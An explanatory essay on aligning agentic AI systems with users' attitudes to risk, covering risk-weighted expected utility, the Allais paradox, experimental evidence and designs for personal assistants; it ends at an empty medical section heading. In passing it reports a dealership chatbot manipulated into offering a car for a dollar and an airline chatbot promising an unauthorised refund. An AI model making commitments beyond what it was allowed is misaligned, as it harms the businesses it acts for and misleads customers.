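# Aligning AI systems with their users' attitudes to risk

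## What an attitude to risk is, and why expected outcomes leave it out

A person's attitude to risk is how they trade a better average result against a wider spread of results or a worse worst case. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average for more safety, and a risk-seeking person accepts a lower average for a chance of more. Economists and philosophers study these differences because people act on them whenever they insure a house or choose between a safe job and an exciting one. The differences now matter for AI too, because developers are building systems that book, buy, drive and invest for people with little supervision, and any such system has to take some risks for its user. Risk alignment is the problem of how those risks ought to fit the user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024)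 calls it an underappreciated part of AI alignment, which is the work of making AI systems serve human ends. The paper introduces the problem with an example of two people choosing a restaurant.

### Two diners

Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is new and fashionable and takes no reservations. Restaurant B is mediocre, but anyone who books is guaranteed a table. Both prefer A by the same margin, valuing a dinner there at more than twice a dinner at B. Both put the chance of getting into A at about 50%. Nate tries to get into A, while Kate books B.

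Let a dinner at B count for 1, a dinner at A for 2.2 and an evening without a table for 0. Decision theorists call such numbers utilities, and use them to stand for how much a person values each outcome. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the only other thing needed is the probabilities. For a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

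EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and a rational person picks the option with the highest total. Trying A comes to 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1. Booking B comes to 1. So Nate chooses correctly and Kate, who has the same utilities and the same probabilities, does not. An assistant built on this formula would send both of them to stand in line outside A, because the formula has no place where Kate's caution could go.

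The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that has such a place. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Buchak starts by rearranging the ordinary sum. One can read any gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of chances of something better. At A, Kate is sure of at least 0, and she has a 50% chance of 2.2 more than that. Expected utility theory gives the improvement a weight equal to its probability, 0.5. Buchak gives it the weight r(0.5), where r is the person's risk function: r(p) measures how much the best p-share of the outcomes matters to that person's decision. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. With the outcomes in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

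REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)·(u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + … + r(pₙ)·(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

If r(p) = p, this is the same as expected utility, which is how Nate chooses. Suppose Kate has r(p) = p². She gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25, so trying A is worth 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55 to her, and she prefers B, which is worth 1. A convex risk function like Kate's makes a person risk-averse because it gives an improvement proportionally less weight the smaller its chance. A concave one, such as r(p) = √p, makes a person risk-seeking.

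Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the same rule in terms of the weight each outcome gets, which depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. For Kate, the bad evening has a 50% chance but gets three quarters of the weight in her decision, and the good evening gets one quarter. With r(p) = p², she tries A only once the chance of a table passes about 67%, whereas Nate tries it above about 45%. The function need not be that steep to keep her away at even odds, since any r(p) = pᵏ with k above roughly 1.14 is enough.

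The rule also handles gambles with more than two outcomes, and Buchak's own example has four. Someone must choose between keeping a dull, stable job with utility 4 and joining a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value drops to 3.10 and the person keeps the stable job, but with r(p) = √p it rises to 4.88 and the person joins the start-up.

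A near-tie in the average can thus hide an arbitrarily large disagreement. Clatterbuck and colleagues give three bets that hardly anyone would treat as equivalent, though each has an expected utility of 4.5. The payoffs are in units of utility, and the last column applies Kate's risk function to them.

| Bet | Good result | Bad result | EU | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coin toss | 50%: win 10 | 50%: lose 1 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
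| Enormous coin toss | 50%: win 1,000,010 | 50%: lose 1,000,001 | 4.5 | about −500,000 |
| Lottery | one in a million: win 5,500,000 | otherwise: lose 1 | 4.5 | about −1 |

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure result that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. It is the result c for which u(c) equals the gamble's value, whether that value is calculated as EU or as REU. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) gives the textbook example of a person who takes £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300. The gamble pays £150 on average, so its certainty equivalent for this person is at least £50 below the average. Experimenters use the ratio of the certainty equivalent to the average payoff as a measure of risk attitude. In one set of trials that the economics teaching site EconPort describes, this ratio fell as the prizes grew.

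Some people also dislike not knowing the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion, and others ignore very small chances. Clatterbuck and colleagues set both aside and focus on people like Kate, who know the odds and care more about avoiding the worst results than about getting the best ones.

### Two sources of caution

Expected utility theory allows for one kind of caution. If each further pound adds less utility than the one before, the first £100 can add more utility than the next £200, and a person who maximises expected utility will then take a sure £100 over a coin-flip between nothing and £300. But people can also be cautious for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), also by Buchak, illustrates this with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys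 a second cup as much as the first, but will not risk a guaranteed cup without a very valuable upside. Offered one cup for certain or a coin-flip between none and two, both take the one cup. The first drinker does so because a second cup is worthless to them, while the second drinker is cautious about risking value itself, an attitude philosophers sometimes call global sensitivity or "pure" risk aversion.

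Diminishing marginal utility of money and aversion to risk itself can lead to the same choices in many gambles. Suppose one person maximises expected utility, and their utility is the square root of the pounds they receive. A miser values every pound equally but has the risk function r(p) = p². Both put the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of £300 at £75. They agree on every gamble that pays one prize or nothing, because (p√x)² equals p²x. They disagree if £100 is added to both outcomes, so that the gamble pays either £100 or £400. The first person's certainty equivalent is then £225 and the miser's is £175. The first person was worried about being short of money, and the guaranteed £100 removes most of that worry, but it does nothing to reduce the miser's aversion to risk.

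There is also reason to doubt that curved utility could account for all the caution people show. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, under expected utility theory, somebody who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum whatever. The curvature needed to explain the first refusal, repeated at every level of wealth, means that large gains add very little utility. A risk function avoids this result. With utility linear in dollars and r(0.5) = 0.47, a person refuses the small bet but accepts the large one once the prize reaches about $1,130. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes Rabin's theorem as strong evidence that concave utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. But the theorem assumes that the person would refuse the small bet at any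 level of wealth, and a defender of expected utility theory can deny that real people would refuse it so uniformly.

### The objection from derived utilities

That defender has a better reply, which concerns what a utility is. Others can't observe the number 2.2 in Kate's head, but they can observe which gambles she takes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that one can construct utilities from such choices if the person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two lotteries. Second, her preferences do not run in a circle. Third, for any lottery she ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to her. Fourth, if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery, a condition called independence. Anyone who meets all four behaves as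 if maximising the expectation of some utility function, and only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

To find Kate's utility for a dinner at B, we give an evening without a table the value 0 and a dinner at A the value 1. The utility of B is then the chance of a dinner at A that she would find exactly as good as a sure dinner at B. It is about 0.67 for Kate and about 0.45 for Nate. A 50% chance of A has an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than B's utility for Nate but less than B's utility for Kate. So Nate tries A, Kate books B, and both are maximising expected utility.

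On this view, the story of the two diners wrongly assumes that Kate and Nate value the restaurants in the same way. If getting no table has a value of zero, valuing A 2.2 times as much as B means being willing to accept a 50% chance of A in place of a guaranteed B. Kate would not accept that gamble, so she values the restaurants differently from Nate, even if she feels the same about the food. Once an assistant has derived her utilities from her choices, maximising expected utility already respects all her caution. Risk alignment would then be part of careful, ordinary preference learning rather than a separate problem.

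The objection succeeds for a person whose choices meet the four conditions, but the miser shows how people's choices might not meet them. An assistant that follows the recipe with him, using gambles that pay one prize or nothing, will infer that his utility is the square root of money. It will then price the gamble between £100 and £400 at £225, though he would gladly sell it for £200. No assignment of utilities to sums of money can represent his caution, because it depends on what else the gamble could pay.

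In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known evidence that ordinary people are like this. The table shows his two choices as draws from a hundred tickets. It also gives the options' values, using utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, and r(p) = p² for the last column.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | EU | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
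| First choice: safe | $1m | $1m | $1m | 1 | 1 |
| First choice: risky | $0 | $5m | $1m | 1.04 | 0.985 |
| Second choice: likelier prize | $1m | $1m | $0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Second choice: bigger prize | $0 | $5m | $0 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

Most people take the safe million in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes, so by independence they should make no difference, and on the other eleven tickets the two choices are identical. No utilities can fit both preferences, because the first requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) and the second requires it to be smaller. Buchak's rule fits both, giving the safe million 1 against 0.985 for the risky option in the first choice, and the bigger prize 0.015 against 0.0121 for the smaller one in the second. The difference is that the risky option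 gives up a guaranteed million in the first choice, while in the second there is no guarantee to lose and a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance.

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people a similar pair of questions with smaller sums. Collins reports in *Anomalies in expected utility theory* that, in one, 82% took a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to later studies that found Allais-type preferences in economic and healthcare choices.

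### Is the Allais pattern a mistake?

Many defenders of expected utility say that the Allais choices are a mistake. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its classic form for subjective probabilities, made those choices himself when he first saw the problem. He then convinced himself that he had erred, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Ahmed, in his review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, observes that a mismatch between Savage's theory and what people do may have no bearing on what they ought to do.

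The charge has some substance, as splitting the first Allais choice into two steps shows. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million. Anyone who draws one of the other eleven chooses between $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Before the draw, a person with r(p) = p² plans to take the million, because that plan is worth 1 and the alternative 0.985. If one of the eleven tickets comes up, the million is still worth 1, but the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24. The person therefore switches to the gamble, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Such inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about theories of this family, and it is awkward for a system that has to act in many small steps. Buchak holds that neither this argument nor any other shows that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Another dispute is whether her rule still yields the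 Allais choices if the safe million is treated, realistically, as the start of a life that may yet go well or badly. Buchak defended the rule's handling of Allais in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

Instead of rejecting expected utility theory or the Allais choices, one can redescribe the outcomes, as the reviewer of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes. Getting nothing after refusing a sure million is worse than merely having nothing, because of the regret. If "$0 and regret" is treated as a separate outcome, the Allais choices no longer conflict with expected utility. But with enough redescription, any choice becomes consistent with the theory, and the theory no longer rules anything out.

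Accounting for Kate's caution by giving restaurant A a lower score creates a more practical problem for an assistant. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare her with Tate, who is risk-neutral and just dislikes the food at A. Kate and Tate make the same booking tonight, and a single score per restaurant may describe them equally well. But if A starts taking reservations next month, Kate will want to go there and Tate won't. Her assistant will get this right only if it records what she likes separately from how much risk she takes to get it.

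Savage was quite possibly right about himself, and a good part of the caution people show may be error. Even so, the objection from derived utilities fails, because it implies that nobody would ever have to decide what to do about a person's attitude to risk. If people's choices among gambles contain mistakes, a system that acts for them must either reproduce the mistakes or depart from the choices, and either way somebody has to make that decision.

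### How common caution is

All this would matter little if most people were like Nate. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested whether they are, using real money. They gave their subjects a list of ten choices between a safe option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment was the same for both options and rose by one in ten with each row, from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the tenth. The safe option has the higher average payment in the first four rows and the risky option in the other six, so a risk-neutral person chooses the safe option four times and then switches. More than four safe choices show risk aversion, and fewer show risk seeking. After each list, the experimenters drew one row at random and played it.

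Most of the 175 subjects in the main sessions were students, and some were business-school faculty. Many repeated the list with payments twenty times as high, sometimes hypothetical and sometimes in cash. To play the high-stakes cash round, they had to give up their winnings from the first round, and all of them agreed.

| Stakes | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real money | 8% | 26% | 66% |
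| Twenty times higher, hypothetical | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Twenty times higher, real money | 6% | 13% | 81% |

In Holt and Laury's experiment, about two thirds of participants were risk-averse with less than four dollars at stake, and about four fifths were when the safe option paid at least $32 and the risky one could pay only $2. In a small group who played for ninety times the original amounts, 6 of 18 refused the risky option every time it could leave them with only $9. Raising imagined stakes had no such effect, and Holt and Laury conclude that people underestimate how far they will go to avoid a real risk. An AI system set up by asking its user a few hypothetical questions may therefore underestimate how risk-averse the user will be when the stakes are real.

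In a comment on *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Harrison et al. (2005) objected that the order of the tasks might have influenced the results, since subjects played a low-stakes round, and often a hypothetical one, before they played for high cash stakes. Holt and Laury answered with new data in a second *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* paper. The criticism mainly affects the finding about how steeply caution rises with the stakes. Subjects already made 5.2 safe choices on average in the first list, before any other lottery could have influenced them. A more important limit is that these lists contain only gains. In later work, Laury found that most subjects were averse to risk over gains and close to neutral over losses, so one person may need more than one setting.

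The experiment also leaves open which of the two sources of caution explains the subjects' choices. Holt and Laury could fit a single utility curve to their data, from a few dollars to several hundred, without the absurdities that Rabin derived, but they had to apply it to the winnings and leave out the subjects' other wealth. The percentages therefore show that most people are not risk-neutral about money, but they cannot show that people are cautious about value itself. The Allais choices are better evidence of that kind of caution.

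People also tend to be risk-averse outside the laboratory. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the economist Hans Binswanger, who in 1980 offered farmers in India lotteries that sometimes paid more than a month's income, and found that nearly all the farmers were at least somewhat risk-averse. They add that people commonly give up 20% to 50% of a gamble's average value for certainty, though the figure for any one person varies with the method of measurement.

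### What risk alignment means

Thoma points out that designers of AI systems usually start by writing an objective function that scores outcomes, rather than by deriving utilities from preferences between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. For a self-driving car, the function might cover arriving quickly, using little fuel and avoiding accidents, with a weight for each. The designers then program or train the system to maximise the expected score, which is how the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent's behaviour. Because the score measures how far a goal has been reached and was not derived from the gambles a user would accept, designers cannot assume that it already reflects the user's caution. They could curve the score to reflect that the second unit of a good matters less than the first. Apart from that adjustment, a system that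 maximises the expected score is risk-neutral about whatever it scores, and Thoma notes that the literature seldom acknowledges this.

Risk alignment is the fit between the risks an AI system takes for a person and the risks that person accepts or would accept. By contrast, a system that aligns only expected outcomes has the user's values and the odds right, and takes whichever option has the best average outcome. Nate would be happy with such a system, but Kate would go without dinner half the time, even though the assistant had her taste in restaurants exactly right.

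The words "would accept" are in the definition because a user has often never faced the gamble in question, or has misunderstood it, and may think differently on reflection. They also leave room for disagreement about what a good fit requires. An AI system might copy Kate's caution, or it might tell her that she would do better over a year of dinners to try A, and let her decide again.

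## A personal assistant that books, buys and plans for its user

Suppose Kate now has an AI assistant that also books her flights, writes messages in her name and pays with her card. Many of these tasks involve a gamble. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two connecting journeys. With a long layover, the journey has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. With a short layover, it has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20, since a delay may make the traveller miss the second flight. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so Nate has no reason to prefer either if he minds every hour equally. For Kate, whose risk function is r(p) = p², the short layover is as bad as a journey sure to take about 18 hours, while the long layover is as bad as one sure to take about 15.7.

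The example comes from the work that made risk alignment a subject of its own. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published it in 2024, and OpenAI funded it through a grant for research on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In it, Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that two recent studies of how to align such systems had not explicitly discussed attitudes to risk. Its three parts cover what suits users, what developers owe and stand to lose, and whether a system can learn one person's attitude to risk at all. OpenAI is itself a developer, and the second part discusses developers' legal and reputational interests at length.

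### Three views of choosing for someone else

People have long made choices for one another, and Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three views of how they should do so if rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk. In the central case, the decision-maker acts for one other person, agrees with that person about the odds and the value of each outcome, and knows their attitude to risk.

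- On the deferential view, the decision-maker should adopt the other person's attitude, or the best guess at it after reasonable steps to find out.
- On the permissive view, the decision-maker may act on any rationally permissible attitude, including their own.
- On the required view, the decision-maker must act on one particular attitude, whatever either person's own may be. Risk neutrality is one candidate, and the most cautious reasonable attitude is another.

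An assistant that defers to Kate books the long layover. On the permissive view, an assistant may book either option. On the required view, the choice depends on which attitude to risk is required. An assistant that must be risk-neutral could toss a coin, while one that must be very cautious would book the long layover even for Nate.

Thoma finds two main arguments for deference. One is that a person's attitude to risk helps to settle which gambles are in their interest, so the short layover could be good for Nate and bad for Kate even though they value every hour alike. The other is that respecting people's autonomy means choosing as they would have chosen. On the permissive side, the philosopher Luc Bovens points to the responsibility that people feel when a risk they took for someone else turns out badly. A trustee may reasonably refuse to take such a risk, even if the beneficiary would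 have taken it. This argument applies poorly to an AI assistant, because the responsible party is the developer, who has never met Kate and whose reluctance to answer for a missed flight has little to do with what is good for her.

The way people actually choose for others gives an assistant little guidance. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose bear little relation to what they choose for those others. People sometimes take fewer risks for someone else than they would for themselves, and sometimes more.

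Deferring to Kate's attitude to risk also requires deciding whether to apply it to each dinner or to many dinners together. Kate books restaurant B because she thinks about one evening at a time. Suppose her assistant arranges one dinner a week, and the value of a year of dinners is their sum. Always booking B gives her 52. Always trying A gives her 57.2 on average, and over so many evenings good and bad luck largely even out. If we apply Kate's own risk function to the total for the year, trying A every time is worth about 52.7 to her, so she ought to side with Nate. With these numbers, A becomes the better choice for her at 39 dinners.

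Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, holds that people should evaluate whole series of choices rather than each choice in isolation, and points out that repetition shrinks the practical difference between attitudes to risk. So an assistant that copies what Kate does each evening would book different restaurants from one that applies her attitude to risk to the whole year, though both would in some sense be deferring to her. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a saver who is cautious about each investment and also about the sum they will retire on. Considering the whole year seems right for dinners, but it does not help with the flight to a sister's wedding, which happens only once.

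### The adviser who gambled and won

Clatterbuck and colleagues use the case of a financial adviser to show what is at stake between the three views. A fairly cautious client learns that her adviser put her retirement savings on an extremely risky bet that could have lost her everything. The bet paid off, and she has slightly more money than a safer investment would have given her. Did the adviser deprive her of anything she values?

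That depends on what an attitude to risk is. Buchak treats it as a strategy for getting what one wants. On this view, the client wants money and caution is only her way of pursuing it, so the adviser got her what she wanted in a way she would not have chosen. Other philosophers, including Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, hold that people value chances for their own sake. On their account, the client may have cared about the safety of her savings as well as their size. Winning the bet does not change the fact that her savings were unsafe while it was running.

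An example of two air travellers makes the second account plausible. Pat and Matt equally dislike waiting in airports and equally dislike missing flights, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. Pat seems to mind her long wait less than Matt would, because it is safe. If her caution were only a strategy, she would find the wait as tedious as he would. Some people also see their caution or daring as part of who they are, and would feel estranged from choices that went against it even if the results were good.

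The usual reasons for deferring to a person's values also apply to their risk attitudes if those attitudes matter in themselves, but much weaker grounds for deference remain if the attitudes are only a means to the person's ends. In that case, Thoma argues, someone who pursues the person's ends with any reasonable attitude to risk is already pursuing that person's good. Respect for autonomy might still call for deference, but only if a risk attitude is the kind of thing that deserves respect. Thoma compares it to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two equally good heads of lettuce. Someone buying lettuce for this shopper would not wrong them by choosing the one on the right. Caution could be a habit of that sort, or it could be closer to a resolution about how to live.

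The adviser's bet is too extreme to be an ideal test. Hardly any reasonable attitude to risk would allow someone to stake a cautious client's whole retirement, so the adviser acted wrongly on all three views, and would have needed the client's consent besides. The views differ on milder risks. Suppose the assistant books Kate the short layover and she gets home early, in 8 hours. She has nothing to complain about if her caution is only a means, but if she values safety in itself, she can still complain that she spent the journey exposed to a risk she did not want.

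Most people's caution is probably partly a strategy and partly something they value for its own sake, and Thoma expects the two to be hard to tell apart in practice. Deference still seems the better rule for an assistant that runs errands and knows its user's attitude. Kate would otherwise make these choices herself, and Thoma thinks the duty to defer may well be stronger there than in public policy. Wrongly treating her caution as only a strategy is also the worse mistake, because it takes away something she values. If the assistant wrongly treats her caution as an end, it gives up some of the average result, as she would have done without it. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou 2026), a Princeton student thesis on therapeutic uses of AI, also defends deference wherever a patient's attitude is known.

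A cautious person may, however, be glad to have somebody more daring act for them, and Kate may have wanted an assistant exactly because she always ends up at B. The assistant should therefore defer to her view of how it should take risks, and treat her past bookings only as evidence of that view.

### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues turn the three views into two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or narrowly limits, and a user who wants a different attitude picks a different tool. They compare the designs using three criteria from a definition by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, on which an assistant is aligned with users if it benefits them, when they ask for it, in the way they expect.

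| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | It gets results in the way the user would | It gets results by tested good practice |
| Control | The developer calibrates it to the user | The user makes an informed choice among several tools |
| Predictability | Users know themselves, and the fit is close | The developer publishes each tool's record |

The three can conflict. A traveller who insists on approving every connection has more control, but may get home later if she misjudges how often flights run late. She would also have little need for an assistant if she could predict which bookings would turn out best.

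Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an off-the-shelf travel assistant that comes in three versions: very risk-averse, less risk-averse and risk-neutral. The developer tests each version in simulations or with trial users, and publishes how many flights its users missed, how long they spent in airports on average and how much their expenses varied. American rules already require similar disclosures for the investment options in company retirement plans.

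Figures like these would turn a vague label into a concrete trade-off. Suppose the very cautious version gets people to the airport three hours before departure and misses one flight in 200, while the neutral version allows one hour and misses one in 20. Over 200 flights, a user of the cautious version waits 400 more hours and misses nine fewer flights, which is about 44 hours for each flight saved. Users can decide whether that is worth it without knowing what a risk function is.

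A proxy has little track record, because it has only one user. Kate would have to trust that it fits her attitudes closely and that she knows those attitudes herself, and she could not easily check either. After reviewing the methods for measuring risk attitudes, Clatterbuck and colleagues in fact suggest sorting users into a few broad classes, at least as a starting point. But a published record is based on other people's journeys, so a user who always changes planes at one badly run airport will miss more flights than the record indicates.

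The choice of design also depends on the task. An attorney or a personal assistant represents a client, and other people treat the representative's actions as the client's own. A travel agent is more like a tool for getting a ticket. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is the most plausible view for representatives, because a representative with a very different attitude to risk misrepresents the client. They leave open which view suits tools. Kate's assistant acts as a representative when it writes to her employer to ask for more money, perhaps without mentioning that it is an AI system, and a bold message makes her look bold. It acts as a tool when it buys her a ticket, and nobody forms an opinion of her from the purchase. So a single product might need to match her attitude to risk closely in its messages but could offer her a simple menu for its purchases.

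### How much the developer decides

An assistant could copy its user's attitude to risk exactly, take the same attitude for every user, or compromise between the two. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, ordered from least to most developer control. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to Kate's dinner.

| Arrangement | What happens to Kate |
|---|---|
| 1. Pure deference | The assistant predicts what she would do and books B |
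| 2. Deference with guardrails | It books B, but it would not copy her if the developer considered her attitude unreasonable |
| 3. Partly calibrated default | It starts as risk-neutral and tries A, then moves some of the way towards her caution |
| 4. Calibration to a group | It takes the risks that are common among people of her age, sex or background |
| 5. Menu of fixed attitudes | She picks the cautious version, which books B |
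| 6. Fixed attitudes that vary by situation | The developer makes the assistant bolder with dinners than with savings, and she cannot change this |
| 7. One fixed attitude | The assistant treats her exactly like Nate, and dinners exactly like savings |

The main reason to give the developer more control is that some users are reckless. Guardrails are easy to justify when that recklessness endangers others. But if the assistant gets a dinner reservation wrong, only the user suffers, so a developer who overrides the user must appeal to the user's own good. Philosophers call this paternalism and disagree about when it is justified. For errands like this, a developer who can implement either of the first two arrangements has little reason to go much further down the list.

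Guardrails should also restrain some forms of caution. The surest way to get Kate a table on Saturday is to reserve at four restaurants and cancel three of the bookings on the day. That would suit a very cautious diner, but it would shift her risk onto the restaurants. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn more generally that an AI agent may use reckless means to achieve a cautious aim.

### When the assistant does not know its user

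A new assistant knows nothing about its user's attitude to risk, so even one that acts as a proxy needs a default. Buchak proposes the Risk Principle, under which someone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise choose as if the person had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. The rationale is that the chooser should take only risks that no reasonable person could reject as too great.

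Buchak tentatively suggests that caring about five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. The risk function r(p) = p^2.5 comes near to this, with 82% of the weight on the worse half. An assistant with that function would try restaurant A only if the chance of a table was above about 73%, compared with 67% for Kate and 45% for Nate. The principle does not require the assistant to look only at the worst case, because that would give no weight to the good things a risk can bring.

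To support the principle, Buchak describes a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive them in that car, but she would not need their permission to arrive late because she was fixing the belts, even if it turned out that they would all have preferred to ride without them. By contrast, someone who does not know a friend's taste in ice cream may choose chocolate or vanilla for them on very slight grounds, since neither flavour is the default. With risk, Buchak thinks the default is caution. She admits that she does not know why, and that decision theory does not obviously suggest such an asymmetry.

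Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a lost gain can harm someone as much as a loss. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client reduces the chance of losing the original investment, but also the chance of a large profit, which the client values. Insisting that exposing people to losses is worse than depriving them of gains is itself strongly risk-averse. A developer who relies on that judgement to choose a default is therefore applying an attitude to risk that users may not share.

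The formulas don't imply that too much caution is generally a smaller mistake than too little. Suppose dinner at B is worth 1 to each diner. Trying A is worth 0.55 to Kate, so she loses 0.45 if the assistant sends her there. Nate loses only 0.1 if it books B for him, so between these two diners the cautious mistake is smaller. But a risk-seeking diner with r(p) = √p values trying A at about 1.56 and loses 0.56 if the assistant books B, which is more than Kate loses from too little caution.

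A better argument for a cautious default is that there are more people like Kate. If a hundred diners divided as Holt and Laury's subjects did with a few real dollars at stake, and had the three risk functions just used, they would lose about 7 dinners in total if the assistant booked B for everyone and about 30 if it tried A. But this supports a default near the typical user's attitude to risk, not one at the edge of what is reasonable. Buchak is unsure whether averages can justify a choice for an individual, though her principle allows them where they are good evidence of what that person would want. Much of the carpool example's force may come from its stakes. Broken seat belts can kill people and lateness seldom does, so a risk-neutral driver would normally fix the belts too.

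Buchak (2026) has since argued, in a July talk, that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens fairly across people. In an earlier version of this idea, she treated a person's possible future selves rather like different people, whose claims are stronger the worse off they would be. That would explain the asymmetry, but Thoma asks why those claims should no longer count once the person's attitude to risk is known. There may also be exceptions in the other direction. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that one may sometimes take a riskier option for another person even though it does not have the highest expected utility, and finds this easier to justify when all the options are bad, which is rarely the case when booking dinner.

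The assistant need not keep its default attitude to risk for long. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a particularly bad result, the assistant could tell the user how likely that result was (say, 20%) and ask whether to go on making such decisions. They expect this to reveal more about the user's attitude than a rating of the result would. But somebody who has just missed a flight is likely to ask for more caution than they would want on an ordinary day. The assistant would do better to ask the same question after some of the gambles that paid off.

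### Who answers for a risk the user would have refused

Suppose the assistant books Kate the short layover, which she would never have chosen herself, and she is stranded overnight. For about two decades, writers on the ethics of technology have worried that nobody is responsible for a result like this. Neither the developer nor Kate controlled the booking, and blaming the software makes no sense. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that an AI agent often acts jointly with certain people. Nyholm imagines a bank robbery in which a child carries the gun and an adult supervises. The child does most of the work, but the adult bears most or all of the responsibility because the adult started the robbery and is ready to step in if necessary.

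It then matters who decided how much risk the assistant would take. If Kate read the records and chose the risk-neutral version, she accepted some of the responsibility for missed connections. If the developer sold her a proxy that was supposed to book as she does, she can fairly say she didn't choose this risk, and the developer should answer for the bad fit. If the booking came from a default she never saw, the developer chose the risk for her. In that case the developer was negligent if nobody had tested how often the default leaves people stranded, and reckless if tests had shown an unreasonable risk and it went ahead without adequate precautions.

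The law need not divide things up this way. In 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues called the legal position of AI agents murky and expected a patchwork of judgments. They compare two chatbots that made promises on a company's behalf. A Chevrolet dealership's chatbot offered a new car for a dollar after a user manipulated it, and the dealership did not have to honour the offer. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that went against company policy, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. They also expect that courts may come to treat very closely calibrated agents as genuine proxies, which would reduce the developer's legal liability. A developer could then have a financial reason to prefer agents that defer to the user, whether or not that was best for the user.

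Asking for approval before each purchase leaves the final decision to the user, but an approval counts as an endorsement only if the user has the time and information to judge what the agent is about to do. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged only the test driver. Drawing on this case, Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers against using last-second approvals to escape liability.

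With purchases, the missing information is often the risk itself. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Kate will have to cancel a trip. A non-refundable ticket costs £100 and a refundable one £150. The refundable ticket costs £112.50 on average, so Nate would buy the non-refundable one. Kate gives the 75% chance of travelling a weight of only 0.56. So long as the trip is worth more to her than the fare, the refundable ticket counts in her decision as a certain cost of about £84, and she prefers it. A spending limit of £200 would not protect her preference, because it would allow either ticket. A message asking her to approve a £100 ticket would not protect it either, since she may well say yes without realising that there was a choice. To give her real control, the message would have to show both fares and the chance that she will have to cancel.

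## Choosing a medical treatment for a patient

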